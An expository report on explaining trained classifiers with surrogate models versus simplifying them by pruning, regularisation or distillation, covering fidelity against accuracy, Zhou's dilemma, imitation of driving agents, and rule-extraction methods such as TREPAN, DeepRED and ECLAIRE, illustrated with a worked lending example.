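# Explaining a Trained Classifier with a Surrogate Model versus Simplifying It by Pruning, Regularisation or Distillation

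## Explaining a trained classifier and changing it

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as tumours into benign or malignant, or loan applications into likely repayment or likely default. A learning algorithm usually builds it from past examples, and the models that predict best are often so large that nobody can follow how they reach an answer. A bank or hospital that wants to understand its classifier can keep using it and describe it with a second, simpler model, called a surrogate. It can also simplify the classifier itself by removing parts of it, retraining it with a penalty for complexity, or training a smaller model to replace it. Both approaches can produce the same small model, but they have different consequences for the people whose cases the system decides.

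### A lender's classifier

Suppose a lender holds records of 5,000 past loans. Each record lists some features of the borrower (income, existing debt, years in the present job, missed payments) and the class of the loan, repaid or defaulted. The lender gives 4,000 of the records to a learning algorithm as training data and keeps back 1,000 as test data. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, treat the algorithm's task as a search among all models $h$ of some kind for the one with the smallest average error over the $n$ training loans, that is, the smallest value of

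$$\frac{S(h(x_1), y_1) + S(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + S(h(x_n), y_n)}{n}.$$

Here $x_i$ denotes the features of loan $i$, $y_i$ its true class, and $S$ a measure of the prediction's error. Most algorithms find a good solution rather than the best one. The finished model's accuracy is the share of loans it classifies correctly. The lender measures accuracy on the test data because a model can do well on its training data by memorising them.

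A decision tree is the most readable kind of classifier. It starts with a test on one feature, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment in the last two years. Each outcome leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a class. The standard algorithm for growing a tree is CART (classification and regression trees), which Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) describe step by step in *Interpreting Random Forests*. CART tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split that leaves the classes least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini index, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. If borrowers repaid 3,200 of the 4,000 training loans, the index starts at 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. If 1,000 borrowers had missed a payment and half of them defaulted, while 300 of the other 3,000 did, the two groups have indices of 0.50 and 0.18. Their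 average weighted by size is 0.26, so the split reduces the index by 0.06. CART chooses the split with the largest reduction, then repeats the search within each group without revisiting earlier choices.

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has missed no payment and has debts below 40 per cent of income, predict repayment". A rule set is a collection of such rules. It need not come from a tree, and its rules may overlap, so in some versions the rules have a fixed order and the first that fits is applied.

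Larger models usually predict better than a single tree on hard problems. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and predicts the class by majority vote. A boosted ensemble trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, then adds up the scores of all the trees. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, sums the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. A single tree from a forest is easy to read, but the forests that Mairhöfer and colleagues studied had 500 trees each, and each prediction combines the votes of all 500. A network's individual weights seldom mean anything to a loan officer.

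Suppose the lender's best classifier is a forest of 500 trees. This is the original model, which somebody wants to explain or simplify.

### Four operations

To fit a surrogate, the lender runs the forest over a set of applications, records the class it gives to each, and trains a readable model to predict those classes rather than the true outcomes of the loans. In the formula above, the forest's answer $b(x_i)$ replaces $y_i$, and the search covers only models that a person can read. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it and the original give the same class. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that the procedure needs only the inputs and outputs of the original, so it works on any type of classifier, including one whose internals are a trade secret. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, fits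 a surrogate in five lines of Python: two set up and train a neural network, one collects its predicted labels, and two fit a tree of at most three levels to those labels. Fitting the tree to the true labels instead would produce an ordinary classifier.

Pruning starts from the trained model and removes parts of it, such as the lower branches of a tree, whole trees from an ensemble, or single weights or entire neurons from a network. The pruned model belongs to the same family as the original. Vidal and Ferry (2026) contrast this with surrogates in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, since a surrogate for a forest can be a rule list or a short linear formula. If a lender cuts a forest from 500 trees to 60, the model takes less computation to run but may be no easier to read. Some pruning methods guarantee that the smaller model is functionally identical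 to the original, meaning that it gives the same class on every possible input, but most do not.

Regularisation works during training. The algorithm no longer minimises error alone but the sum

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{complexity},$$

where complexity might be the number of leaves in a tree or the number of features a formula uses, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error on the training data the lender will accept for a simpler model. The best-known case is the LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients in a linear model. Many coefficients shrink to exactly zero, and the features attached to them drop out, so that a formula with forty features might come back with six. Regularisation does not require the forest at all. It makes a new model from the old data, and the lender can then check on which applicants the new model and the forest differ.

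Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. In the original method, as *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) summarises it, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on a set of examples, and any true labels are ignored. Those outputs can be scores as well as classes. If the teacher approves two loan applicants but gives one a 95 per cent chance of repayment and the other 55, the student can learn that difference. Distillation was first meant to save computing resources. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) describes its use where memory and computing time are scarce, and a student made for that purpose may be as hard to interpret as its teacher.

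| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Which model decides afterwards | Can predictions change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a surrogate | The original model's predictions on a set of inputs | A second, readable model | The original model | No |
| Pruning | The original model, usually with data to guide the cuts | The same model with parts missing | The pruned model | Yes, unless the method guarantees a functionally identical model |
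| Regularisation | Training data with true classes, and a penalty for complexity | A newly trained, simpler model | The new model | Yes |
| Distillation | The teacher's outputs on a set of inputs, sometimes with true classes as well | A smaller student | The student | Yes |

### Which model decides

An example with invented figures illustrates the last two columns. Suppose the forest classifies 900 of the 1,000 test loans correctly, an accuracy of 90 per cent. The lender fits a small tree to the forest's predictions, and the tree gives the same class as the forest on 940 of the test loans, a fidelity of 94 per cent. On the other 60, exactly one of the two models is right, because there are only two classes. Suppose the forest is right on 40 of these and the tree on 20. The tree then classifies 900 − 40 + 20 = 880 loans correctly, an accuracy of 88 per cent.

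If the lender uses the tree only to describe the forest, and the forest still makes the decisions, the lending system remains 90 per cent accurate however poor the tree is. For 60 of the thousand loans, the tree will give its readers a wrong idea of what the forest does. This can do harm, for instance when an officer takes a reason from the tree and gives it to an applicant whom the forest declined on other grounds, but it does not change the forest's decision about that applicant.

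Suppose the lender now replaces the forest with the tree. Accuracy falls to 88 per cent, and the prediction changes for 60 in every thousand such applicants. For 40 of them a correct prediction becomes wrong, and for the other 20 a wrong one becomes correct. Pruning the forest, or training a new model under a penalty, can change predictions in the same way, though how many depends on the method and how far the lender takes it. Changing the model can also make decisions fairer. A surrogate may help people notice that the forest treats some group of applicants badly, but the forest will go on doing so until somebody changes or replaces it.

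The tree was identical in both stories, with the same splits and leaves, and the lender had fitted it to the same labels. Nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it was a surrogate or a distilled replacement. Mairhöfer and colleagues in effect assess their trees for both jobs. They fit a CART tree to a forest's predictions, then measure how often it disagrees with the forest and how well it predicts the true outcomes. For comparison, they fit a second tree directly to the true outcomes, using the same algorithm and settings. On a simulated digit-recognition task, the tree fitted to the forest's predictions ranked one place above the tree fitted to the true digits, but the order reversed when 17 irrelevant features were added. This is only one task, and the two scores can conflict, but it suggests why a lender with a good surrogate might be tempted to use it to make predictions.

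The name researchers give a method does not reliably show which model makes the decisions. Henckaerts and colleagues, for example, call their model a global surrogate but build it for use in production. They start from a boosted ensemble that predicts how many claims a motorist will file, compute the average effect of each feature on its predictions, and group feature values with similar effects. They then fit a generalised linear model to the grouped features, and an insurer can present its output as a table and file it with the regulator. They test the method on six motor insurance portfolios of between 67,856 and 677,925 policyholders. Once an insurer uses the table to quote premiums, errors in it affect what drivers pay. The final model is therefore intended to replace the ensemble, although the method is not pure distillation, because the final model learns from actual claims and takes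 only the groupings from the ensemble.

Tan and colleagues did the reverse, using distillation to audit the risk ratings of Lending Club, an online lending company whose model they could neither inspect nor query. They trained two transparent models of the same form on loans issued between 2007 and 2011. One, the student, predicted the company's risk scores, and the other predicted whether borrowers actually defaulted. The student's typical error was about 2.5 points on a scale from 2 to 36. In the model of actual defaults, the extra risk associated with having a mortgage varied considerably with the year of the loan, and was higher in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than afterwards. It varied much less in the student. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have updated its ratings cautiously and with some delay. The student was in effect a surrogate model, since it was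 used to study the ratings and did not change them.

Vidal and Ferry list distillation among the methods for making surrogates, which is reasonable if one looks only at training, since both train a second model on the outputs of a first. For the people affected, it is more useful to distinguish them by deployment. A model fitted to the original's outputs is a surrogate while the original makes the decisions, and a distilled replacement once it takes over. Some systems, which Vidal and Ferry call hybrid, divide the decisions between models. For example, a rule list might decide the clear applications and pass the rest to the forest. The rule list then replaces the forest for the applicants it handles, so its errors are wrong decisions about them.

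### Global and local surrogates

The tree in the lender's example is a global surrogate. It approximates the forest over the whole range of applicants, and the lender fits it on the training data or another representative sample. A local surrogate approximates the classifier only around one prediction. To explain one declined application, the local version in *ReasonX* generates random cases near that application, labels them with the original classifier, and fits a small tree to the results.

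The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain how a classifier labelled a document, LIME makes many copies of the document with random words missing and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$. It then fits a linear formula $g$ with a limited number of words, choosing the weights that make

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

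as small as possible. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as a copy moves away from the original document $x$, so the formula has to match the classifier closely nearby and hardly at all further off. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that told newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. For one post the explanation consisted largely of words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. Here too the explanation left the classifier as it was, and the remedy would be to clean the data and train again.

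A good local fit is little evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter a great deal around one case and hardly at all across the whole model, or vice versa, so two declined applicants may receive quite different explanations of the same forest. A local surrogate also couldn't replace the forest in making lending decisions, because building one for a new applicant requires the forest's predictions. A global surrogate can classify every applicant without the forest, as a pruned, regularised or distilled model can, so the comparisons below use global surrogates.

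## Agreement with the model versus correctness on the task

A global surrogate can classify every applicant, so the lender can mark its answers in two ways: against the forest's predictions, or against what the borrowers actually did. Write $b(x_i)$ for the class that the original model gives to input $x_i$, $g(x_i)$ for the class that the surrogate gives, and $y_i$ for the true class. Over $n$ test inputs,

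$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) = b(x_i)\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(g) = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) = y_i\}}{n},$$

where $\#$ counts the inputs that meet the condition. Putting $b$ in place of $g$ in the second formula gives the original's own accuracy. Fidelity involves no true classes, so the lender can measure it even on new applications whose outcome nobody knows yet.

### Four criteria for extracted rules

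Researchers ran into the difference between fidelity and accuracy in the 1990s, when they were trying to turn trained neural networks into if-then rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for judging such rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted in different training sessions give the same classes to the test cases. Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each. They often reported several of these criteria together. For example, Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented the trees from their method TREPAN as accurate, comprehensible and faithful to the network.

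Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, make a similar distinction for explanations of every kind. Predictive accuracy is how well a model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well an explanation captures what the model has learned. Fidelity is the usual measure of a surrogate's descriptive accuracy, but it is a narrow one because it compares only the two models' outputs. Explaining a finished model affects only descriptive accuracy, while restricting the model to a simple form may lower predictive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues recommend maximising both, which is consistent because one is a property of the model and the other of the explanation. A scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model needs both kinds of accuracy. Someone auditing a lender for unfairness may care more about descriptive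 accuracy, because the audit is meant to find faults in the model.

Accuracy has since lost its place in some lists of criteria for explanations. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of evaluating explanations. They leave accuracy out because it makes sense only for some kinds of explanation, and because it compares a surrogate with the truth and not with the model. They found 34 publications that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original's. (Their own term "fidelity" is broader, and covers whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.)

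### How far apart the two accuracies can be

Fidelity does put a limit on accuracy. Where the surrogate and the original agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the inputs on which they disagree. Let $p$ be the number of inputs that only the original gets right and $q$ the number that only the surrogate gets right. Then

$$\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(b) = \frac{q - p}{n}.$$

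Since $p + q$ cannot exceed the number of disagreements, which is $n\,(1 - \text{fidelity}(g))$,

$$\bigl|\text{accuracy}(g) - \text{accuracy}(b)\bigr| \le 1 - \text{fidelity}(g).$$

In the lender's example, the forest was right on 900 of 1,000 loans and the tree agreed with it on 940, so the tree must be right on between 840 and 960 loans. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right on each of the 60 disagreements. If the forest is right on $p$ of them, the tree is right on the other $60 - p$, and on $900 - p + (60 - p) = 960 - 2p$ loans in total.

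| Disagreements on which the forest is right | Disagreements on which the tree is right | Loans the tree gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 840 |
| 40 | 20 | 880 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 |
| 0 | 60 | 960 |

If the lender added a third class, such as "repaid late", both models could be wrong about a loan on which they disagreed. The forest might be right on 30 of the 60 disputed loans, the tree on 10 and neither on 20. The tree would again be right on 880 loans overall, and the limits would still be 840 and 960.

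The upper limit falls when the original makes few mistakes, because the surrogate can improve on the original only where the original is wrong. If the forest had been right on 980 loans, at most 20 of the 60 disagreements could be on loans it got wrong. The tree would be wrong on at least the other 40, so it could be right on at most 960. If the original were perfect, the surrogate's fidelity and accuracy would be equal.

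*ReasonX* reports an accuracy of 0.851 for a boosted ensemble and a fidelity of 0.921 for a surrogate tree of depth three. If both figures refer to the same records, the surrogate tree's accuracy is between 0.772 and 0.930. A tree of the same maximum depth trained directly on the true classes had an accuracy of 0.802. That is inside the range, so fidelity alone is not enough to determine which of the two trees predicts better.

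Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence of agreement. Two models that are each right on 900 loans may make their 100 mistakes on entirely different applicants, and then they disagree on 200. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests whether simple rules reproduce the behaviour of large models for tabular data, guards against this. One of its criteria is that a rule's accuracy lies within three percentage points of the model's, averaged over 49 datasets. Another is a value of at least 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

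$$\kappa = \frac{\text{fidelity} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a stricter measure than raw agreement when one class is common. If a forest and its surrogate tree each approve 900 of 1,000 applicants, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). A fidelity of 94 per cent then gives a kappa of only 0.67.

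### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, objected to judging one set of rules by both fidelity and accuracy. Zhou had met the problem with an algorithm published the year before, which could run in two configurations. One gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other gave the reverse. The four criteria did not indicate which to prefer.

When a network gets a test case wrong, extracted rules lose accuracy if they copy its answer and lose fidelity if they give the true one. Rules with 100 per cent fidelity therefore make the same mistakes as the network and have exactly its accuracy. Zhou cites six studies in which extracted rules predicted new cases better than the network they came from. Making those rules match their networks perfectly would have reduced their accuracy.

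Fidelity and accuracy conflict only on cases the original model gets wrong. In the lender's example, the tree starts with a fidelity of 94 per cent and an accuracy of 88 per cent. Correcting it on the 40 loans where the forest was right and the tree wrong raises fidelity to 98 per cent and accuracy to 92. In the 20 remaining disagreements, the tree is right and the forest wrong. Making the tree copy the forest on those loans raises fidelity to 100 per cent but lowers accuracy to 90. If the tree instead kept its correct answers there and also gave the true class on the forest's other 80 errors, it would have perfect accuracy but a fidelity of 90 per cent.

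Zhou's solution is to judge rules according to their purpose. Some people use a network only to get a model that is both accurate and readable, which Zhou calls rule extraction *using* neural networks. The network will not make the decisions, so the rules need not agree with it, and they should be judged by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Other people want to understand a network they already have, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. They should judge the rules by fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility, and ignore accuracy.

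On this view, a surrogate that is more accurate than its model is a worse description of it. Suppose the forest wrongly declines applicants who have recently changed jobs, while the small tree has no test for job changes and correctly approves them. An officer who reads the tree will conclude that changing jobs makes no difference, although the forest rejects good borrowers for it. If the tree is right on $k$ more loans than the forest, it must leave out at least $k$ of the forest's errors. A less accurate surrogate may disagree with the original just as often, but one that corrects the original's errors leaves out what people often most want an explanation to reveal.

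### Whether a compromise ever makes sense

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, agrees with this argument and sees "no coherent halfway point" between the two goals. Bewley complains that many researchers still evaluate their models with an improvised mixture of measures, some of which conflict.

This rule works fairly well for judging a finished model, and current formulations of the surrogate's task tend to follow it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the objective as fidelity plus a weighted term for simplicity, with no term for accuracy on the true classes. The hybrid systems that Vidal and Ferry describe trade off accuracy, complexity and the share of cases that the readable part handles. They leave out fidelity because the readable part replaces the original model on those cases.

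People who need to know both how a model behaves and how the world behaves can fit two models. Tan and colleagues did this when they audited Lending Club and a score that the Chicago Police Department used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The Chicago data contained 16 features, but the department said the score used only eight. The other eight, which included race and sex, had no importance in the student model fitted to the scores, but had some in a second model of the same form fitted to the actual outcomes. A single model trained on both targets would probably have put some weight on race and sex, and so misdescribed the department's score on the point that mattered most to the public.

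Agreement with the original model and correctness on the task are easier to combine during training. The original is right on most inputs, so a model that learns to copy it also learns much of the task. Bewley accepts that an original can help train its replacement, as a teacher does in distillation, but the replacement is judged only on its accuracy.

The claim is weakest where a new model takes over from one already in use. Suppose two candidate replacements for the forest are both 90 per cent accurate, but one changes 20 predictions in every thousand and the other changes 200. Zhou's criteria would rank them equally if they were also equally consistent and readable. The lender might well prefer the one that changes fewer, since each changed prediction can mean a returning customer who gets a different answer on the same facts, or a decision that staff must check again. It would be coherent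 to accept a slightly less accurate replacement in order to avoid many such changes. Zhou and Bewley do not weigh this cost, perhaps because they think of the original as something to discard once the readable model is good enough. (Agreement between a student and its teacher comes up again under distillation.)

### Agents that act on their own predictions

Bewley is mainly interested in agents, which are programs that act repeatedly in an environment, such as a controller that drives a simulated car. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. There is usually no list of correct actions to measure accuracy against, so the closest equivalent is the policy's expected value, which is the average total reward the agent earns by following it.

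Fidelity becomes ambiguous too, because each action affects which situation comes next. One can measure agreement on the situations that arise when the original is in control, on those that arise when the surrogate is, or on a selection of especially interesting ones, and the results will generally differ. A surrogate that brakes slightly late may soon be closer to the car in front than the original ever was, and its training data will contain no similar situation. Two policies can also earn the same total reward while behaving very differently.

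Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) report the driving experiment behind this argument in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*. They simulated 11 vehicles on each of five tracks. In each simulation, all the vehicles followed the same hand-written controller, which chose among five levels of acceleration. One controller was a decision tree with 39 leaves, so another tree could in principle copy it exactly. A second used calculations that no finite tree can reproduce. Bewley and colleagues recorded situations and actions, described each situation by 308 candidate features, and grew a large tree on 125,000 examples. They then pruned it in stages and tested trees of several sizes.

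They use "accuracy" to mean agreement with the controller on held-out data, which this report calls fidelity. Fidelity averaged above 90 per cent even for the smallest trees, and levelled off at about 97.5 per cent for the controller that no tree can copy. They then had the trees drive, over 100 runs of up to 1,000 steps each, and counted collisions and traffic jams. Trees with higher fidelity generally did better, but some of the medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest. Bewley later reported that the failure rates differed by about a factor of two, even though the largest trees matched more than 99.9 per cent of the controller's actions on unseen data. That figure presumably refers to the controller that was itself a tree.

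Bewley and colleagues are unsure of the reason, but suggest that a tree with fewer leaves changes acceleration less often and so drives more smoothly. The factor of two may also be less reliable than it sounds, because failures were rare. Over a wide range of tree sizes, failures averaged only one or two for one controller and three or four for the other. Still, the trees that copied the controller best did not drive best, so anyone choosing between them would need to know whether the tree was meant to explain the controller or replace it.

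Bewley finds a similar gap in a study by Coppens and colleagues (2019), who trained trees to copy an agent that played a Mario game. When the trees played the game themselves, their reward levelled off at about 30 per cent below the agent's. Increasing the depth from six to seven doubled the tree's size without improving its play.

### Evidence from regression

An explanation can also have high fidelity but miss what made the original model worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this on regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Requiring exact agreement would be too strict, so Eshbaugh used $R^2$, which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the quantity being predicted. A perfect fit scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Each experiment used a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions,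 and a linear baseline fitted directly to the data.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Against the true costs, the scores were:

| Model | $R^2$ on the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.67 |

The surrogate did worse than the simple formula that the network had beaten. The size of the shortfall is surprising because, if the network had learned the true average cost for each kind of customer, the best linear fit to its predictions would be the same as the best linear fit to the costs. The gap between 0.78 and 0.67 therefore suggests that the surrogate inherited systematic errors from the network, or that limited data affected the linear fits. The insurance figures also come without error margins, so they show that such a shortfall can happen but not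 how often.

A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80 per cent of the income range and tested them inside and outside it. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth. Yet the network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle range to 0.93 in the top tenth, while the surrogate's rose only from about 0.72 to 0.84. The surrogate went from clearly less accurate than the network to somewhat more accurate, and the fidelity score did not reflect this change. In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29.

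The insurance surrogate's $R^2$ on the true costs was 0.20 below the network's, although its fidelity was only 0.08 short of perfect. This is possible because $R^2$ uses squared errors. When 8 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions is unexplained, the surrogate's predictions typically differ from the network's by 28 per cent of a standard deviation. If the network's predictions varied about as much as the true costs, the surrogate's $R^2$ on those costs could have been anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.99. These numbers do not transfer to classifiers, because a surrogate that agrees with the original classifier on 92 per cent of inputs can be at most eight percentage points less accurate on the same inputs.

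A classifier's surrogate can still be less accurate than a simple model trained directly on the data if the original's lead over the simple model is smaller than the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original disagree. In the *ReasonX* example, the ensemble led the directly trained tree by 4.9 percentage points, but the surrogate disagreed with the ensemble on 7.9 per cent of cases, so it could have been less accurate than that tree. In a counterpart to the California result, suppose the tree agrees with the forest on 94 per cent of applicants in each of two regions, but the forest is 90 per cent accurate in one and 70 per cent in the other. The tree's accuracy then lies between 84 and 96 per cent in the first region and between 64 and 76 per cent in the second. A lender considering using its surrogate to make decisions would have to test it against true outcomes in each region,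 alongside a tree of the same size trained on those outcomes.

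## Extracting trees and rules from a trained model

Ordinary tree-growing algorithms produced the surrogate trees described so far, using existing records labelled by the original model. The model can also label invented records, which gives a surrogate a practically unlimited supply of training examples. A lender with 4,000 training loans cannot find out how another 100,000 borrowers would have behaved, but it can invent 100,000 applications and run its forest on them. Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for good ways to use such examples and have argued about whether a method should also look inside the model.

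### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying the model

Algorithms such as CART have little data left near the bottom of a tree. If only 12 of the lender's 4,000 training loans reach a certain node, CART has to choose the next split from those 12 alone. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, adds artificial cases to the 12 and uses the original model to label them. Craven and Shavlik designed it for neural networks, but it needs only the model's predictions, so it would also work on the lender's forest.

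TREPAN begins as other surrogate methods do, by labelling the training data with the original model's classes. The tree starts as a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a leaf and splits it, always taking the leaf $n$ with the largest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)).$$

Here $\text{reach}(n)$ is the estimated share of all inputs that reach the leaf, and $\text{fidelity}(n)$ is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the model. The product is the share of all inputs that reach the leaf and get a different class from the tree than from the model, which is the most that splitting the leaf could add to the tree's fidelity. Suppose one leaf receives 60 per cent of applicants and agrees with the forest on 95 per cent of them, while another receives 10 per cent and agrees on 60 per cent. The products are 0.03 and 0.04, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf first.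 The order matters because the user limits the size of the tree.

Before choosing a split, TREPAN checks that the leaf has a minimum number of cases, which was at least 1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. If only 12 loan applicants from the training data reach the leaf, it generates the other 988. Each invented applicant must satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree, such as "missed a payment" and "debts above 40 per cent of income". Within those constraints, TREPAN draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, and the original model classifies the result. Because TREPAN draws the features separately, some invented applicants will be implausible, such as people with almost no income and enormous debts. The tree may then use splits to describe how the model treats people who never apply.

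TREPAN can use m-of-n splits, which test whether at least $m$ of $n$ listed conditions hold. The lender's tree might contain the split "at least 2 of: no missed payments, debts below 40 per cent of income, five years or more in the present job". A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five splits to express the same thing. To find an m-of-n split, TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, each time either leaving $m$ unchanged or raising it by one. It scores the candidates with the gain ratio, which serves the same purpose as the reduction in the Gini index.

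TREPAN makes a node a permanent leaf when there is a high probability that the model gives the same class to nearly all inputs reaching that node. In the experiments, the probability that the most common class made up less than 95 per cent of those inputs had to be below 5 per cent. Growth also stopped when the tree reached 15 splits, the number in a complete tree of depth four.

### TREPAN's results

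Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four tasks. Two were diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients and inferring the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes. The other two concerned DNA. One was recognising promoters, the stretches where a cell starts to copy a gene, among 468 sequences, and the other was recognising stretches that code for proteins among 20,000. The networks were small by current standards, with at most 40 hidden neurons. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik trained trees on the true classes using C4.5, a standard algorithm similar to CART.

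| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits in C4.5 tree | Splits in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

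TREPAN's trees predicted the true classes better than C4.5's on all four tasks, although TREPAN had learned only from the networks' answers and the difference on the promoters was not statistically significant. The m-of-n splits alone do not explain this, because an algorithm that learned m-of-n trees from the true classes was also less accurate than TREPAN on every task. But counting splits makes TREPAN's trees look simpler than they are, because one split can contain several conditions. Its promoter tree has 23.8 conditions, against 11.2 for C4.5's. On the protein task, TREPAN's tree does have fewer conditions, 36 against 155.

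The promoter results also show that two models with similar accuracy can disagree on many cases. The network and the tree differ by only 3.0 percentage points in accuracy, but they disagree on 14.3 per cent of the sequences. Since there are only two classes, the network must be right and the tree wrong on 8.65 per cent of the sequences (about 40 of the 468), and the tree right and the network wrong on 5.65 per cent (about 26). The network misclassifies 9.4 per cent of the sequences, so the tree gives the correct class on about three-fifths of the network's mistakes. Anyone studying the tree to learn where the network goes wrong would therefore miss most of those mistakes. The voting tree is a much better guide to its network's mistakes, because by the same arithmetic it gives the correct class on only about a sixth of them.

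In a doctoral thesis of the same year, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) also applied TREPAN to ensembles of networks, a network that dealt with exchange rates and one that controlled elevators.

### Methods that look inside the network

TREPAN treats the network as a black box. Other methods use its weights or the activations of its neurons (their outputs for a given input). El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 81 methods, the earliest from 1988. They use the terms from the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues, in which "pedagogical" methods only query the model and "decompositional" methods extract rules from each neuron and then combine them. "Eclectic" methods mix the two approaches, examining the neurons but producing rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

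Early internal methods searched, one neuron at a time, for the combinations of inputs that switch the neuron on. For example, if a neuron has three yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 2, and switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 3, then one input gives 2 and two give 4, so the neuron is equivalent to a 2-of-3 rule. This search is easy, but a neuron with 20 such inputs has 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Many of these methods also assume that a neuron is either fully on or fully off, which is often untrue in trained networks. Craven and Shavlik report that in their earlier work such methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

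Internal methods are less general than methods that only query the model. The argument for them is that a trained network's hidden layers may have already combined the raw features into more useful ones, which a method that uses only inputs and outputs has to rediscover.

### Substituting rules layer by layer

DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016, extended the internal approach to networks with several hidden layers. It works backwards from the output. It first grows trees that predict the network's class from the activations in the last hidden layer. One path might be "if neuron 4 is above 0.6, neuron 9 is below 0.2 and neuron 11 is above 0.5, decline". A reader can't interpret these conditions, so DeepRED replaces each one with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until the rules use only input features.

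Replacing conditions one at a time multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, one of which is that neuron 4 is above 0.6. If each condition takes ten rules to describe, every combination becomes a separate rule, so the original rule becomes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules. The next layer multiplies them again. A later version called REM-D is more efficient, but its running time still grows exponentially.

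*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids the multiplication. It treats the whole if-part of a rule as one yes-or-no question. For each training example, ECLAIRE records whether all three neuron conditions hold, then fits a set of rules that predict the answer from the input features. If this takes ten rules, those ten replace the original rule, instead of a thousand. ECLAIRE also goes directly from each hidden layer to the inputs, skipping the layers between, so errors don't build up from one substitution to the next. It pools the rules from all the layers and classifies a new input by their majority vote. With the standard tree algorithm, its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and at worst with the cube of the number of training examples.

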